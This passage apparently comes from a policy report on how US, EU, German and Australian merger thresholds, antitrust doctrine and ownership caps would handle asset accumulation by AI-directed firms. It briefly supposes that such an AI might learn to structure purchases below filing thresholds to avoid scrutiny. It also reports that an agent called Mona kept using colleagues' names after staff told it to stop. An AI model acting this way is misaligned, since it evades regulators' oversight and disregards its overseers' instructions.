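Holdings in the same company are added together. If a buyer has $80 million of shares in a flour-milling corporation and buys another $60 million, the total is $140 million, which is above the minimum. Purchases of assets from one seller within 180 days are generally added together as well. But under the FTC's rules, the value of a later deal never includes a company that the buyer already controls, even if the buyer got that company from the same seller. According to staff advice from the FTC (2021), a buyer can therefore take over one subsidiary after another from the same parent without adding up their values, unless the parties negotiated the purchases together or structured them to avoid filing.

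A buyer does not have to add together its purchases from unrelated sellers when checking whether it must file. Suppose an AI-directed firm buys 100 unrelated companies in a year for $100 million each. Each purchase is $33.9 million below the minimum, so the firm can acquire $10 billion of assets without filing. If it instead bought one company for $10 billion, it would have to report the deal, pay a $2.46 million fee and usually wait 30 days before closing.

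The HSR Act would not require a report even if one person openly owned all 100 companies through a single holding company. The FTC's anti-avoidance rule would be of little use here. A&O Shearman notes that the rule has rarely been invoked, and 100 real purchases from 100 real sellers are hard to describe as one disguised deal.

State law does not fill the gap either. Washington and Colorado now require companies to send the state attorney general a copy of their federal filing, and California will do so from 2027, but these laws do not cover purchases that need no federal filing.

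### Turnover thresholds in the European Union

The European Union's thresholds depend on turnover, not on the price of the deal. Under the main test, the companies involved must have a combined worldwide turnover above €5 billion, and at least two must each have more than €250 million in the EU. An alternative test lowers these amounts to €2.5 billion and €100 million but requires substantial sales in at least three member states. A deal falls outside both tests if each company makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state.

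In an ordinary takeover, a single buyer has to notify the European Commission only if both it and the target have enough EU turnover. A buyer with €50 billion in sales would not have to report buying a company with €90 million in European sales. Many companies worth $100 million sell less than that in Europe, so most of the 100 purchases would probably go unreported at EU level.

Under EU law, the Commission treats two or more transactions between the same parties within two years as one deal that took place on the date of the last transaction. This prevents a buyer and a seller from splitting one sale into parts that each fall below the thresholds, but the rule does not apply to purchases from 100 different sellers.

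National laws in Europe cover smaller purchases. Germany requires a report if the companies have a combined worldwide turnover above €500 million, one of them has more than €50 million in Germany and another has more than €17.5 million there. A large AI-directed firm buying German companies for $100 million each would have to report many of those purchases, but it could buy any number of bakeries with sales of €3 million each without reporting them.

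### Australia's three-year rule

Australia made notification compulsory on 1 January 2026, and its law comes closest to addressing serial acquisitions. Under the main rule, a buyer must report a deal if it and the target have a combined Australian turnover of at least A$200 million and either the target's own turnover is at least A$50 million or the deal is worth at least A$250 million worldwide. If the buyer's Australian turnover is A$500 million or more, the minimum turnover for the target drops to A$10 million.

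The buyer must also add the target's turnover to that of businesses it has bought in the past three years that sell the same or competing products, wherever in the country they operate. The same A$50 million or A$10 million minimum applies to the total. Businesses with turnover below A$2 million do not count.

Suppose a firm with A$600 million of turnover buys veterinary clinics with sales of A$3 million each. The first three have combined sales of A$9 million and need no report. The fourth brings the total to A$12 million, so the firm must notify the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission and wait for approval. A purchase completed without the required approval is void, so sellers also have a reason to check whether approval is needed.

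If the same firm bought a clinic, a bakery, a printing works and a car wash, it would not reach the minimum, because the four businesses do not compete with one another. The Australian rule is designed to catch a firm that buys many businesses in one trade. A firm that spread its purchases across many trades could still acquire a large share of the whole economy while staying below the thresholds, which is the pattern that matters for aggregate concentration.

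### How buyers respond to the threshold

Unreported deals would matter less if companies behaved the same way whether or not they had to file. A 2001 change in US law let economists test this. As *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty* describes, Congress raised the minimum value for reporting from $15 million to $50 million and dropped a separate trigger based on the percentage of shares bought. Many mergers suddenly became exempt from filing, although the ban on mergers that harm competition still applied to them.

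The economist Thomas Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, studied this change with a difference-in-differences design. He compared changes among newly exempt deals with changes over the same period among larger deals that still had to be reported, so that trends common to both groups cancelled out. Antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors among them rose sharply. Wollmann attributes almost all of the rise to firms responding to the weaker scrutiny. The reporting requirement had evidently deterred many of these mergers, including ones the agencies would never have had to challenge in court.

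Stapp (2019) objected in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that a rise in mergers between competitors does not show that customers were worse off. Some of these mergers lower costs, and most markets can lose one small competitor without prices rising.

Later research on dialysis clinics partly answers this objection. Patients need treatment several times a week and cannot easily travel far, so a local merger can leave them with little choice. Microeconomic Insights' *How to Get Away with Merger* reports that exempt dialysis mergers almost completely escaped enforcement, and that they concentrated local markets and reduced the quality of care. Requiring companies to report every dialysis merger between 1996 and 2017 would have cost about $10 million and produced about $2 billion in benefits. However, dialysis is an unusually favourable case for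 reporting, and the ratio of benefits to costs would be lower in an industry such as baking.

Buyers also seem to adjust their prices to stay below the threshold. The accounting scholars John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart found about 40% more deals just below the US threshold than expected. *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition* (2021), their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that the rising threshold has left the vast majority of US mergers and acquisitions without antitrust review.

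All of these buyers were run by people, so the evidence applies to AI-directed firms only by analogy, though probably a close one. An AI system that compares thousands of possible targets could easily add "worth less than $133.9 million" to its criteria. Nobody would need to tell it to avoid scrutiny, because it might learn that deals requiring a filing take longer to close.

In 2020 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to list the acquisitions they had made between 2010 and 2019 without reporting them, using its power to demand information from companies outside an ordinary investigation. The study, published in September 2021, covered 616 transactions worth more than $1 million each, or about 12 per company per year. Of these, 94 were above the value threshold in force at the time but did not require a filing because of an exemption or another part of the test.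 Another nine would have passed the threshold if it had included deferred payments and payments conditional on later events.

The study did not assess whether any of these purchases harmed competition. But the FTC needed a compulsory order to get a full list of purchases by five of the most closely watched companies in the world, and by then the oldest purchases were more than ten years old. An obscure AI-directed firm would be less likely to receive such an order.

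### Reviewing deals that nobody had to report

The US agencies can sue over a merger that did not have to be reported, even after it has closed, though the Congressional Research Service describes such cases as rare. One of the FTC's eight merger enforcement actions in fiscal 2025 concerned a deal that the parties had not reported under the HSR Act.

Some other countries give their authorities a call-in power to review deals that did not have to be reported. In Britain notification is voluntary, and the competition authority can open a case on its own initiative if a deal meets certain tests of turnover or market share. It normally has four months after a completed deal becomes public.

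The European Commission has no call-in power, so it tried to get a similar power through referrals from member states. In 2021 it persuaded several member states to refer Illumina's purchase of Grail. Illumina, an American company, makes machines for reading DNA, and Grail was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the deal met neither the EU thresholds nor those of the countries that referred it. The Commission prohibited the takeover in 2022 and fined Illumina €432 million for closing it during the review. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a country cannot refer a deal it has no power to review under its own law. The Commission withdrew its decisions, but by then Illumina had separated from Grail.

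A year earlier, in its *Towercast* judgment of March 2023, the Court of Justice had held that national authorities can examine a completed, unreported merger under the ban on abuse of a dominant position. The case concerned TDF, which transmits television signals in France and bought a smaller competitor called Itas in 2016 in a deal below every threshold. Another competitor, Towercast, complained. Such a merger breaches the ban only if the buyer already dominates a market and the purchase substantially impedes competition there. An AI-directed firm with small shares in hundreds of markets would meet neither condition.

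Since the *Illumina* ruling, referrals of small deals have depended on national call-in powers, which several member states now have. Italy can demand notification within six months of closing if the companies are large enough and the deal poses a concrete risk to competition in Italy. In 2024, it used this power on the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli software company, and referred the deal to the Commission. The Commission approved the purchase, and Nvidia challenged the referral in court.

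Call-in powers work best for a prominent deal that worries somebody. Towercast was a direct competitor, and financial newspapers cover Nvidia's acquisitions. If an AI-directed firm buys a family-owned packaging company for $20 million, the price may never become public, and competitors may have no reason to complain. Officials would have to discover the purchase within the time limit and find a competition problem in that one deal. They could not call it in merely because it was the buyer's eightieth acquisition that year.

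### What a filing reveals

A buyer that passes the US threshold must name its ultimate parent, list its subsidiaries and larger minority shareholders, and report its US revenue by industry. It must also attach any study of the deal's effect on competition prepared by or for an officer or director. An AI-directed firm might have no such study to attach if an AI chose the target and assessed its competitors, and the owner was told only that the purchase had gone through. The form does not clearly cover the AI's own records. Officials could demand those records in a second request, which opens an in-depth investigation, but they would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

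For a year the agencies received more. The FTC expanded the form with effect from 10 February 2025, and a federal court in Texas struck the change down on 12 February 2026. The old form returned on 19 March, when an appeals court refused to keep the new one in force during the appeal, as Cleary Gottlieb's *The Old HSR Form is Back (For Now)* (2026) explains. Companies may still use the expanded form voluntarily. The agencies lost several kinds of information that they could otherwise expect with every filing:

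- Owners. Filers had to give more detail about people and entities able to influence the merged company, including some investors behind private equity funds. Under the old form, a limited partnership has to name its general partner but not the other partners.
- Past purchases. Under the old form, the buyer lists companies acquired in the previous five years in industries where it overlaps with the target, leaving out the smallest. The expanded form extended this duty to the target and covered overlaps that the parties described in words, even where their industry codes differed.
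- Plans. Filers had to explain why they were making the deal, describe how the two businesses competed or supplied each other, and attach studies prepared for the person leading the deal team as well as for directors.

The information about past purchases was meant to expose roll-ups, in which an investor buys many small competitors in one line of business. It would have helped only once the buyer made a purchase large enough to report. If the firm with 100 unreported acquisitions then bought a bakery group for $300 million, even the expanded form would have shown officials only its earlier purchases in businesses that overlapped with the bakery group's.

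The Texas court based its ruling on cost. The FTC estimated that the expanded form added an average of 68 hours to a filing that had previously taken 37. This roughly tripled the cost of compliance, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay*. The court put the extra expense at about $139.3 million a year and noted that 92% of reported deals lead to no further inquiry. It also found that the FTC could not name one illegal merger in the old form's 46 years that the new form would have prevented. That standard is hard to meet, because an agency seldom knows much about mergers it failed to notice. But the court had a point about the 92% of deals, where the parties would have paid to provide information that officials did not need.

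The appeal is on hold until 31 December 2026, as Gibson Dunn's *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule* (2026) reports. The FTC told the court it aimed to publish any new proposal by the end of the year, according to DLA Piper (2026). A&O Shearman expects a final replacement in early to mid-2028, so the old form could remain in use until then.

In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the agencies asked what it would cost filers to disclose their use of AI in preparing the filing, including in choosing which documents to submit. They did not ask about disclosing that an AI had chosen the target.

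Officials also rely on filers to be honest. A company that fails to comply with the HSR Act faces a penalty of up to $53,088 a day, a maximum that was due to rise in early 2026, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment*. That is about $19.4 million a year. Penalties for large investors can be much higher. Robinson (2026), in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*, reports a proposed $250 million penalty against the private equity firm KKR, which the Justice Department had accused of altering and withholding documents in its merger filings. A penalty of this size should concern any human owner, but it would have less effect on a firm without one, unless the firm's AI had reason to protect its assets.

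### Counting purchases cumulatively

Legislators could close the gap in the 100-purchase example by applying the threshold to the total value of everything a buyer acquires within a certain period. Members of Congress have proposed this for housing in the Housing Acquisitions Review and Transparency (HART) Act, which would count all the residential property one buyer acquires in a calendar year as a single acquisition. At $400,000 a home, an investor would pass the $133.9 million minimum with its 335th purchase of the year. A general version would add together a buyer's purchases of companies in every industry, even if those companies were unrelated.

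The argument against requiring firms to report every deal is that most small deals are harmless. *Stealth Mergers* (2024) explains the reasoning for the current exemption, which is that if small mergers rarely threaten competition, exempting them saves companies money and time. Since reportable deals make up only 15–20% of the total, agencies would receive five to seven times as many filings if every deal had to be reported. The burden would also be heavier for small firms. For the firm that spent $10 billion on 100 companies, the lowest filing fee of $35,000 per deal would total $3.5 million, or 0.035% of what it paid. For a chain of dental practices that buys a clinic for $2 million, the fee would be 1.75% of the price, and the dentist selling the clinic might have to wait a month for the money.

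A cumulative threshold could avoid most of this cost if buyers who crossed it had to submit a list instead of a full filing. For example, any buyer that spent more than $500 million on companies and business property in a year could have to send the agencies a table with the name, price and industry of each purchase. It would pay no fee and would not have to wait before closing. Few dental chains spend that much, and an AI-directed firm could produce the table easily because its systems would already hold the data. Officials would learn of some purchases only after closing, which is a real weakness, but at present they may not learn of them at all.

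Such a list would almost certainly need an act of Congress. The Texas court required the FTC to show that the benefits of extra information outweigh its costs, and measured those benefits largely by the illegal mergers the information would prevent. Buying 100 unrelated companies is not illegal, so a list designed to reveal such buying would show little benefit under that test. Congress would also have to decide whose purchases to add together. If the list followed the HSR Act's definition of control, fifty companies with scattered owners but the same AI operator could each spend $400 million a year, $20 billion in total, and none would have to submit a list.

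## What merger and monopoly law can forbid

An authority that learns of a purchase still needs a legal ground to stop it. In the United States, the main ground is Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914. The Department of Justice's *Overview* of the US merger guidelines explains that Section 7 prohibits acquisitions that may substantially reduce competition or help create a monopoly. The harm must arise in a particular line of commerce and part of the country. In the EU, the European Commission can prohibit a merger that would "significantly impede effective competition". Neither test depends on the buyer's total size.

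### How officials judge a single deal

Officials usually begin by defining a market, meaning a group of products sold in an area that customers regard as substitutes. They often imagine that one company sold all of these products and estimate whether it could profitably raise the price by about 5%. If too many customers would switch to other products, officials add those products to the market. Supermarket bread may belong in the same market as bakery bread, but car washes belong in a different one because customers don't substitute them for bread.

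They then measure how concentrated the market is, usually with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all the firms' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A market with five equal firms has an index of 5 × 20² = 2,000, and a monopoly has 100² = 10,000. If two firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by

(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, the US agencies presume that a merger is unlawful if it raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30% of the market. The companies can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that new competitors could easily enter. The agencies can also challenge a merger below these levels, perhaps because the two companies are each other's closest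 rivals, but they need other evidence of harm.

These figures come from guidelines that the agencies issued in December 2023, under President Biden, and that the Trump administration kept. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, argued that guidelines would be of little use to businesses and courts if every new administration changed them, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Navigating the Evolving Global Antitrust Landscape*. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* describes the guidelines as still shaping reviews, though they do not bind courts (Congressional Research Service, 2024). They seem to have had less effect than their critics feared. *Considering Judicial Treatment Of The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (Quillian and Nabili, 2025) found that the agencies had not brought cases on the more aggressive theories, and *The 2023 Merger Guidelines and High-Tech Merger Enforcement* (Snyder, 2026) found no effect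 on enforcement against high-tech mergers.

On 7 December 2026 the European Commission adopted new guidelines for mergers notified from 1 January 2027, replacing texts from 2004 and 2008, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). The Commission wants to help European companies grow into global champions and will give more weight to innovation, investment and resilience. It still intends to block deals that give a few companies too much power at consumers' expense, as The Brussels Times' *EU eases merger rules to enhance businesses' ability to compete* (2026) reports. The April draft listed several thresholds below which a merger would normally raise no concern, including a combined share below 25%, and a combined share below 50% with a rise in the index of less than 150, according to Mondaq's *A New Playbook for M&A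 in the EU*.

Officials object to very few deals. US companies reported about 2,000 deals in fiscal 2025, and the agencies issued 41 second requests and took 18 enforcement actions (Ciani-Dausch, Belin and Hart, *Latest Annual HSR Report Highlights Continuity and Divergence Under Second Trump Administration*). Only four of the second requests concerned deals worth $300 million or less. In the EU, more than 99% of merger decisions over ten years were clearances, and about 95% of those clearances had no conditions (European Commission, *Commission opens consultation on draft of new Merger Guidelines*).

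### One purchase across 200 markets

Suppose an AI-directed firm has 3% of each of 200 markets and buys a rival with 2% of each. The Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index rises by 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 points in every market, far below the 100 points needed for a presumption against the merger. The firm now has 5% of each market, so if assets are proportional to market share, its assets have grown by two thirds. Officials could examine all 200 markets and find nothing to object to, because customers in each have lost one small supplier among many.

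The firm could then repeat the purchase with other rivals of the same size:

| Share before the purchase | Rival's share | Rise in the index | Share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 2% | 12 | 5% |
| 5% | 2% | 20 | 7% |
| 15% | 2% | 60 | 17% |
| 25% | 2% | 100 | 27% |

After twelve purchases, the firm would hold 27% of every market and nine times its original assets. No single purchase would have raised the index by more than 100 points, and each would have stayed within the levels in the EU's April draft. But treated as one transaction, the twelve would raise the index by 27² − 3² − 12 × 2² = 672 points. If the markets were already concentrated, a merger of that size would be presumptively unlawful in the United States.

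### Treating a series of purchases as one

Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 8*, the US agencies may assess the cumulative effect of such a series of acquisitions instead of judging only the latest one. They look at the firm's past acquisitions, including attempted ones, and at documents and testimony about its plans. But the guideline covers only acquisitions "in the same or related business lines", so it would help against the firm that bought twelve direct rivals but not against one that bought a bakery, a printing works and a car wash.

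The leading case began in September 2023, shortly before the agencies finalised the guideline, when the FTC sued US Anesthesia Partners (USAP), which runs anaesthesia practices, and Welsh Carson, the private equity firm that founded it. The FTC alleged that they had spent more than a decade buying nearly every large anaesthesia practice in Texas and had used the resulting power to raise prices. The FTC said this cost Texans tens of millions of dollars a year, according to Brach Eichler's *FTC Reaches Deal to Restore Competition in Texas Anesthesia Market* (2026).

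In May 2024 a federal judge allowed the case against USAP to continue but dismissed the claims against Welsh Carson, holding that a minority investor without control was not liable for USAP's conduct, according to BriefGlance's *USAP Settles Landmark FTC Antitrust Case Over Texas Market*. The FTC could still have brought a separate administrative case against Welsh Carson, but the two settled in January 2025. Welsh Carson agreed to limit its involvement in USAP and to notify the FTC of certain future purchases of medical practices.

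USAP reached a settlement in principle on 23 April 2026. Becker's ASC's *Antitrust case against USAP paused amid settlement talks* reports that the terms are confidential while the company makes changes over 180 days, and that a final agreement needs approval from the FTC and the court. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Order on Motion for Stay* (2026) paused the proceedings until 18 November, and no final settlement has been reported since. The court has therefore not decided whether the series of purchases was unlawful. A private lawsuit over the same acquisitions is due for trial in January 2028.

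The case is encouraging for the FTC because the judge let it challenge a pattern of purchases that had built up over many years. But the facts were unusually favourable, since the purchases concerned one medical service in one state and executives had discussed the strategy in documents the FTC could quote. Welsh Carson's dismissal also suggests a difficulty with AI-directed firms. A company that operates the AI for a hundred clients may plan all their purchases without owning a single share, so it could argue that it has even less control than a minority investor such as Welsh Carson. The analogy is imperfect, because an operator that runs a client's daily business does much more than invest in it.

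### Conglomerate mergers and the turn against big buyers

A merger between companies in unrelated markets, called a conglomerate merger, does not raise the concentration index. If a firm with no bakeries buys a chain with 60% of a region's bread sales, the index rises by 2 × 0 × 60 = 0. Bread buyers have as many suppliers as before, and the calculation does not include the new owner's total assets. A firm could buy the leading company in each of 200 unrelated markets without changing the concentration of any of them.

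American law used to be more hostile to large buyers. According to the Department of Justice, Congress strengthened the Clayton Act in 1950 partly because large corporations had used wartime capital to buy up one small business after another. In *Von's Grocery* (1966), the Supreme Court ruled against the merger of two Los Angeles supermarket chains that together had only 7.5% of the city's grocery sales. The index after the merger was below 300, according to PYMNTS's *Two Bridges Too Far*. A judge who applied *Von's* strictly might have forbidden even some of the small purchases in the 200-market example.

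The Court also found grounds to stop conglomerate mergers, though each ground still involved harm in some identifiable market:

- Reciprocal buying. Consolidated Foods, a large food company, bought Gentry, which made dried onion and garlic. Suppliers who wanted to keep selling to Consolidated had a reason to buy Gentry's products. The Court ruled against the deal in 1965.
- Entrenchment. Procter & Gamble, a household goods company and a very large advertiser, bought Clorox, the leading maker of liquid bleach. In 1967 the Court held that its advertising power could discourage smaller bleach makers and deter new ones.
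- Potential competition. The Court also objected that Procter & Gamble might have started selling bleach itself if it had not bought Clorox.

In 1969 the Justice Department tried to go further and sued ITT, a telephone and electronics company that had bought hundreds of unrelated businesses. One of the acquisitions it challenged was Grinnell, a maker of fire sprinklers. Besides making claims about particular markets, the department argued that the wave of acquisitions by big diversified companies would harm competition in many markets, without identifying which. A federal court in Connecticut rejected this broader argument in 1970. The judge reasoned that the Clayton Act requires harm in a specific line of commerce, and that Congress would have to change the law if it ought to cover economic concentration in general. ITT settled the following year, giving up several businesses but keeping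 Hartford, a large insurance company, and the Supreme Court never ruled on the argument.

Congress considered such a change in 1979. A bill sponsored by Senator Edward Kennedy would have banned mergers between two companies that each had more than $2 billion in assets or sales, about $9 billion in today's money. Companies that each had more than $350 million would have had to show that their merger improved competition or efficiency, or sell businesses as large as the smaller partner. The bill did not pass, and it would have missed most gradual accumulation because both limits applied to the target as well as the buyer. A huge company could still have bought one small company after another, unless a target held a large share of a significant market.

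By then judges and economists were losing confidence in the doctrine. Until the 1970s, many economists had believed that concentrated markets led companies to behave badly. The Chicago School then gained influence, arguing that large firms were often large because they were efficient (Crane 2024, *Antitrust After the Coming Wave*). On that view, the *Procter & Gamble* ruling looked perverse because the Court had counted cheaper advertising against the merger. To assess claims about potential competition, judges had to guess which markets a company might otherwise have entered, and in 1974 the Supreme Court demanded firmer proof.

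The conglomerates also did badly. The economists David Ravenscraft and F. M. Scherer found in 1987 that acquired businesses usually became less profitable, and that buyers later sold about a third of them. Head offices had struggled to manage businesses in unfamiliar industries. The economist Lawrence White later estimated that aggregate concentration in the United States fell during the 1980s, so the danger that had alarmed Congress seemed to have passed without a new law.

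### Whether to revive the doctrine

AI managers could remove the weakness that broke up the old conglomerates, which was their inability to run unrelated companies. Crane argues that designing a car and designing a shoe may be similar prediction problems for an AI, however different they look to people. A system that began by writing insurance policies might learn to prevent fires, then to build houses, and eventually to build aircraft. If that happens, a firm that buys unrelated companies may no longer have to sell them ten years later. Skyfall's mixed results with three small online businesses are too little evidence to show whether AI can manage such a range of companies.

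Conglomerates can also weaken competition in a way the index does not measure. Two firms that compete in 200 markets each have a reason not to cut prices in one, because the other can retaliate in the remaining 199. Pricing software makes the retaliation faster. Crane discusses law professor Jonathan Baker's proposal that courts presume an agreement between certain firms that compete in several markets and set prices by algorithm. A merger authority could use the same reasoning to oppose a purchase that would make two such firms competitors in many more markets, although it would need evidence that they avoid undercutting each other.

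The broadest argument for revival is political. Kulveit and colleagues worry that large AI-run holdings could bring influence over governments and culture, which a firm can have without charging monopoly prices. But judges required to assess political power would have no usable measure of it. Nobody could tell a bakery owner in advance whether a sale to a given buyer was lawful, and owners who wanted to retire would lose a bidder. The efficiency objection would also become stronger if AI could run unrelated companies well, because blocking its purchases would keep those companies under worse management.

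The authorities have revived some of the old ideas in a narrower form. Guideline 6 of the US merger guidelines covers mergers that entrench or extend a dominant position, which PYMNTS's *New DOJ-FTC Merger Guidelines* calls a return to conglomerate theories that the agencies had rejected in modern times. The EU's April draft also included entrenchment, according to A&O Shearman's *EU merger control reimagined*, and treated portfolio effects as a separate concern, according to Houthoff's *Unpacking the EU’s Draft Revised Merger Guidelines*. Portfolio effects can arise when a seller gains power by offering a range of products that the same customers buy, such as several leading brands of drink. A firm with 5% of each of 200 unrelated markets doesn't have a dominant position to entrench or such a range of products.

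Reviving the ITT argument in court would therefore be a poor way to control accumulation. The Connecticut judge's objection still applies, because the statute still requires harm in a line of commerce. Congress could set a limit in dollars or as a share of all assets, which companies could check before signing a deal. The limit would have to apply to the buyer's total holdings, not only to the size of each target, or it would repeat the main flaw in the 1979 bill.

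### Growth from a firm's own profits

Merger law does not apply to a firm that reinvests its earnings in new shops and factories, which leaves the law on monopolies. Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids a company to monopolise a market, but US courts do not treat having a monopoly as an offence in itself. The government has to prove that the company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it gained or kept this power by excluding rivals instead of through a better product, good management or luck. Courts rarely find monopoly power where a company has less than half of the market, and they often look for considerably more.

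In 2024 a federal judge held that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly in internet search by paying Apple and others to make its search engine the default on their devices, which kept rivals from reaching many users. The judge did not object to Google having first attracted users with a good search engine.

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union likewise forbids the abuse of a dominant position, not the position itself. EU courts presume dominance at a market share of 50%, and the Commission seldom finds it below 40%. Unlike US law, Article 102 can also cover unfairly high prices. The Commission has used that power sparingly, but using it could in principle reduce the profits available for a dominant AI-directed firm to reinvest.

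Neither merger law nor monopoly law would stop a firm that grew from 3% to 27% of each of 200 markets by building better shops. It would not have monopoly power in any of them, and its conduct would be lawful even if it did. This is sensible, because companies that risked punishment for winning customers would have less reason to lower prices or improve their products. Customers also benefit when an AI-directed firm sells cheaper bread. But the law does not distinguish between a firm that pays its profits to human owners and one that keeps all of them to expand.

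### Crane's argument that AI undermines antitrust

Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks that even the limited protection of monopoly law will weaken. He argues that antitrust depends on four assumptions, each of which AI and related technologies could undermine:

1. Information. Prices in competitive markets are the best evidence of what people want and which producers are efficient. AI systems may come to predict both more accurately than prices reveal them.
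2. Incentives. Competition pushes managers to serve customers, whatever their private motives. An AI follows the objective its developers give it, so a regulator could examine that objective directly.
3. Scale. An economy can work with many independent firms. AI systems that improve with more data and more tasks may favour a few enormous ones.
4. Conduct. Courts can recognise and prevent collusion and exclusion. An AI may reach the same results by a route that nobody can reconstruct.

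Crane illustrates the difficulty with conduct using the example of an ice cream machine on a beach. Its AI is told to maximise profit and never to price below marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more ice cream. The AI learns to adjust its prices to the weather, the number of bathers and the presence of other sellers. Whenever a competitor arrives, it cuts the price to just above marginal cost, and eventually competitors stop coming. US law on predatory pricing normally requires a price below some measure of cost, so this pricing breaks no rule. The machine's records may not even contain a strategy of exclusion for a court to find, because the AI has only learned which prices earn the most over time.

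A firm could protect its profits in hundreds of local markets this way and reinvest them in more assets. But the strategy depends on how credible the threat is. A larger competitor with its own AI could stay on the beach and match the price, and Crane accepts that in the short run AI may help targeted competitors and enforcers as well as dominant firms.

Crane expects merger control to outlast the rest of antitrust. Two companies still have to ask permission to merge, however opaque their software is, and officials who can no longer police conduct may become more willing to block mergers. He thinks this could last for years or decades. But a firm that can grow without limit on its own does not need to merge, and its smaller competitors will eventually leave the market. Merger law might then do little more than keep a handful of giant companies from combining.

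Much of this depends on the assumption about scale, which is the least certain. Crane acknowledges that the gains from size may level off. Economists in the late nineteenth century also argued that heavy fixed costs made monopoly or collusion inevitable, and they were wrong. Crane replies that breaking up Standard Oil or AT&T caused only small losses, whereas breaking up a giant AI-run firm might deprive the public of cheaper goods and life-saving medicines, which voters would not accept.

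Companies' short lifespans are another reason for doubt. Crane cites the physicist Geoffrey West's finding that about half of listed companies disappear within ten years. At that rate, only about 11% would survive for 32 years, roughly the time a $1 billion firm earning 30% a year would need to reach 1% of all assets. However, West counts a takeover as a disappearance, so a vanished company's assets may have passed to a larger owner. West also attributes companies' decline to their growing specialisation, and Crane suspects that an AI-run company that can move into new trades would not age in the same way.

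Crane's preferred remedy is to regulate the AI's objective rather than the monopolist's prices. A regulator could require the monopolist's AI to pursue social welfare and to share the gains among customers, workers and owners. This would cover a firm that grows only from its profits, which merger control cannot reach. But Crane assumes that an AI's goals are easy to read. Agents like Luna and Mona receive short instructions in ordinary language, and much of their behavior comes from training, which nobody can read in the same way. Mona kept using colleagues' names after staff told it to stop. A regulator would need to check a firm's actual purchases and prices as well as the goal in its AI's instructions.

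## Laws that limit size or ownership directly

Some laws restrict what one owner may hold even if no customer is worse off. They apply to banks, broadcasters, farmland and, in a few countries, whole business groups. They come closer than merger law to limiting accumulation itself.

A law that limits the size of firms needs a measure of size, and the choice of measure affects which firms reach the limit first. *Aggregate Concentration in Israel, 1995–2015*, a book chapter by the economist Konstantin Kosenko, tracks concentration in production, industry and the control of companies. A landlord with $10 billion of warehouses may collect $700 million a year in rent, while a supermarket chain with $10 billion of annual sales may own assets worth only $3 billion. The landlord would reach a limit on assets before the chain did, but the chain would be first to reach a limit on sales.

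### Two ceilings for American banks

The 10% ceiling on deposits comes from the Riegle-Neal Act of 1994, which let banks operate across state lines nationwide. The federal regulator that must approve a purchase applies the limit to the combined deposits of a banking group and every bank it controls. JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, has long held more than 10% of deposits and can still grow by winning new depositors, which is exempt. It was also able to buy First Republic in May 2023 because the ceiling does not apply to purchases of failing banks.

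After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress added a rule that a financial company may not take over another company if the combined group would owe more than 10% of what all financial companies owe. The Federal Reserve enforces this limit under its *Concentration Limit (Regulation XX)* (2014) and publishes the total owed by all financial companies each year by 1 July. For this rule, a bank's liabilities are roughly its risk-weighted assets minus its capital. In 2015 the total was about $21.63 trillion, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Fed Calculates Liability Concentration Limit* (2015), so the limit for a combined group was about $2.16 trillion.

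Internal growth is exempt here too, since the rule covers only mergers, takeovers and purchases of substantially all of a company's assets. With the Federal Reserve's consent, a company above the ceiling can make acquisitions that increase its liabilities by a total of up to $2 billion over twelve months. The first $100 million requires only a notice within ten days of closing. Both allowances combine purchases from different sellers, which the US merger thresholds do not do, so American regulators already have a working example of a cumulative count.

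The liabilities ceiling would do little to restrain an AI-directed industrial firm. It covers financial companies, so an industrial firm would come under it only by buying a bank or in a few other special cases. Even then, a firm that had grown by reinvesting its profits could own $3 trillion of factories with little or no debt and stay under the ceiling. Congress chose to cap liabilities because it was worried about the damage a large, indebted bank can do when it fails.

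### Breaking up corporate pyramids

Other laws limit how one owner can control many companies. In a pyramid, a family might own 51% of one company, which owns 51% of a second, which owns 51% of a third. The family controls all three, but its economic interest in the third is 0.51³, or about 13%. With seven layers, its interest in the last company would be 0.51⁷, or less than 1%. The rest of the money comes from outside shareholders.

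*Regulatory Measures to Dismantle Pyramidal Business Groups* (Hamdani, Kosenko and Yafeh, 2020) reports that in the early 1930s about twenty business groups, many of them pyramids, controlled more than half of the assets of non-financial companies in the United States. President Roosevelt thought antitrust law could not deal with them. Congress limited electricity and gas groups to two layers and made them sell businesses outside one industry or region. It also taxed dividends passed between companies, which made each extra layer more expensive. The groups' share fell from 55.2% in 1932 to 9.3% in 1950. According to research cited in the paper, ordinary antitrust enforcement played only a small part in this decline.

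After the Second World War, the American occupation of Japan took over shares amounting to more than 40% of the country's corporate assets, dissolved the holding companies at the top of the large family business groups, and sold most of the shares to employees and local residents. But it left the banks almost untouched, and within a few years banks and companies had bought blocks of shares in many of the same firms. Similarly, a government could split an AI-directed group among a hundred new owners, but if they all hired the same AI operator, that operator would still make the decisions.

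### Israel's concentration law

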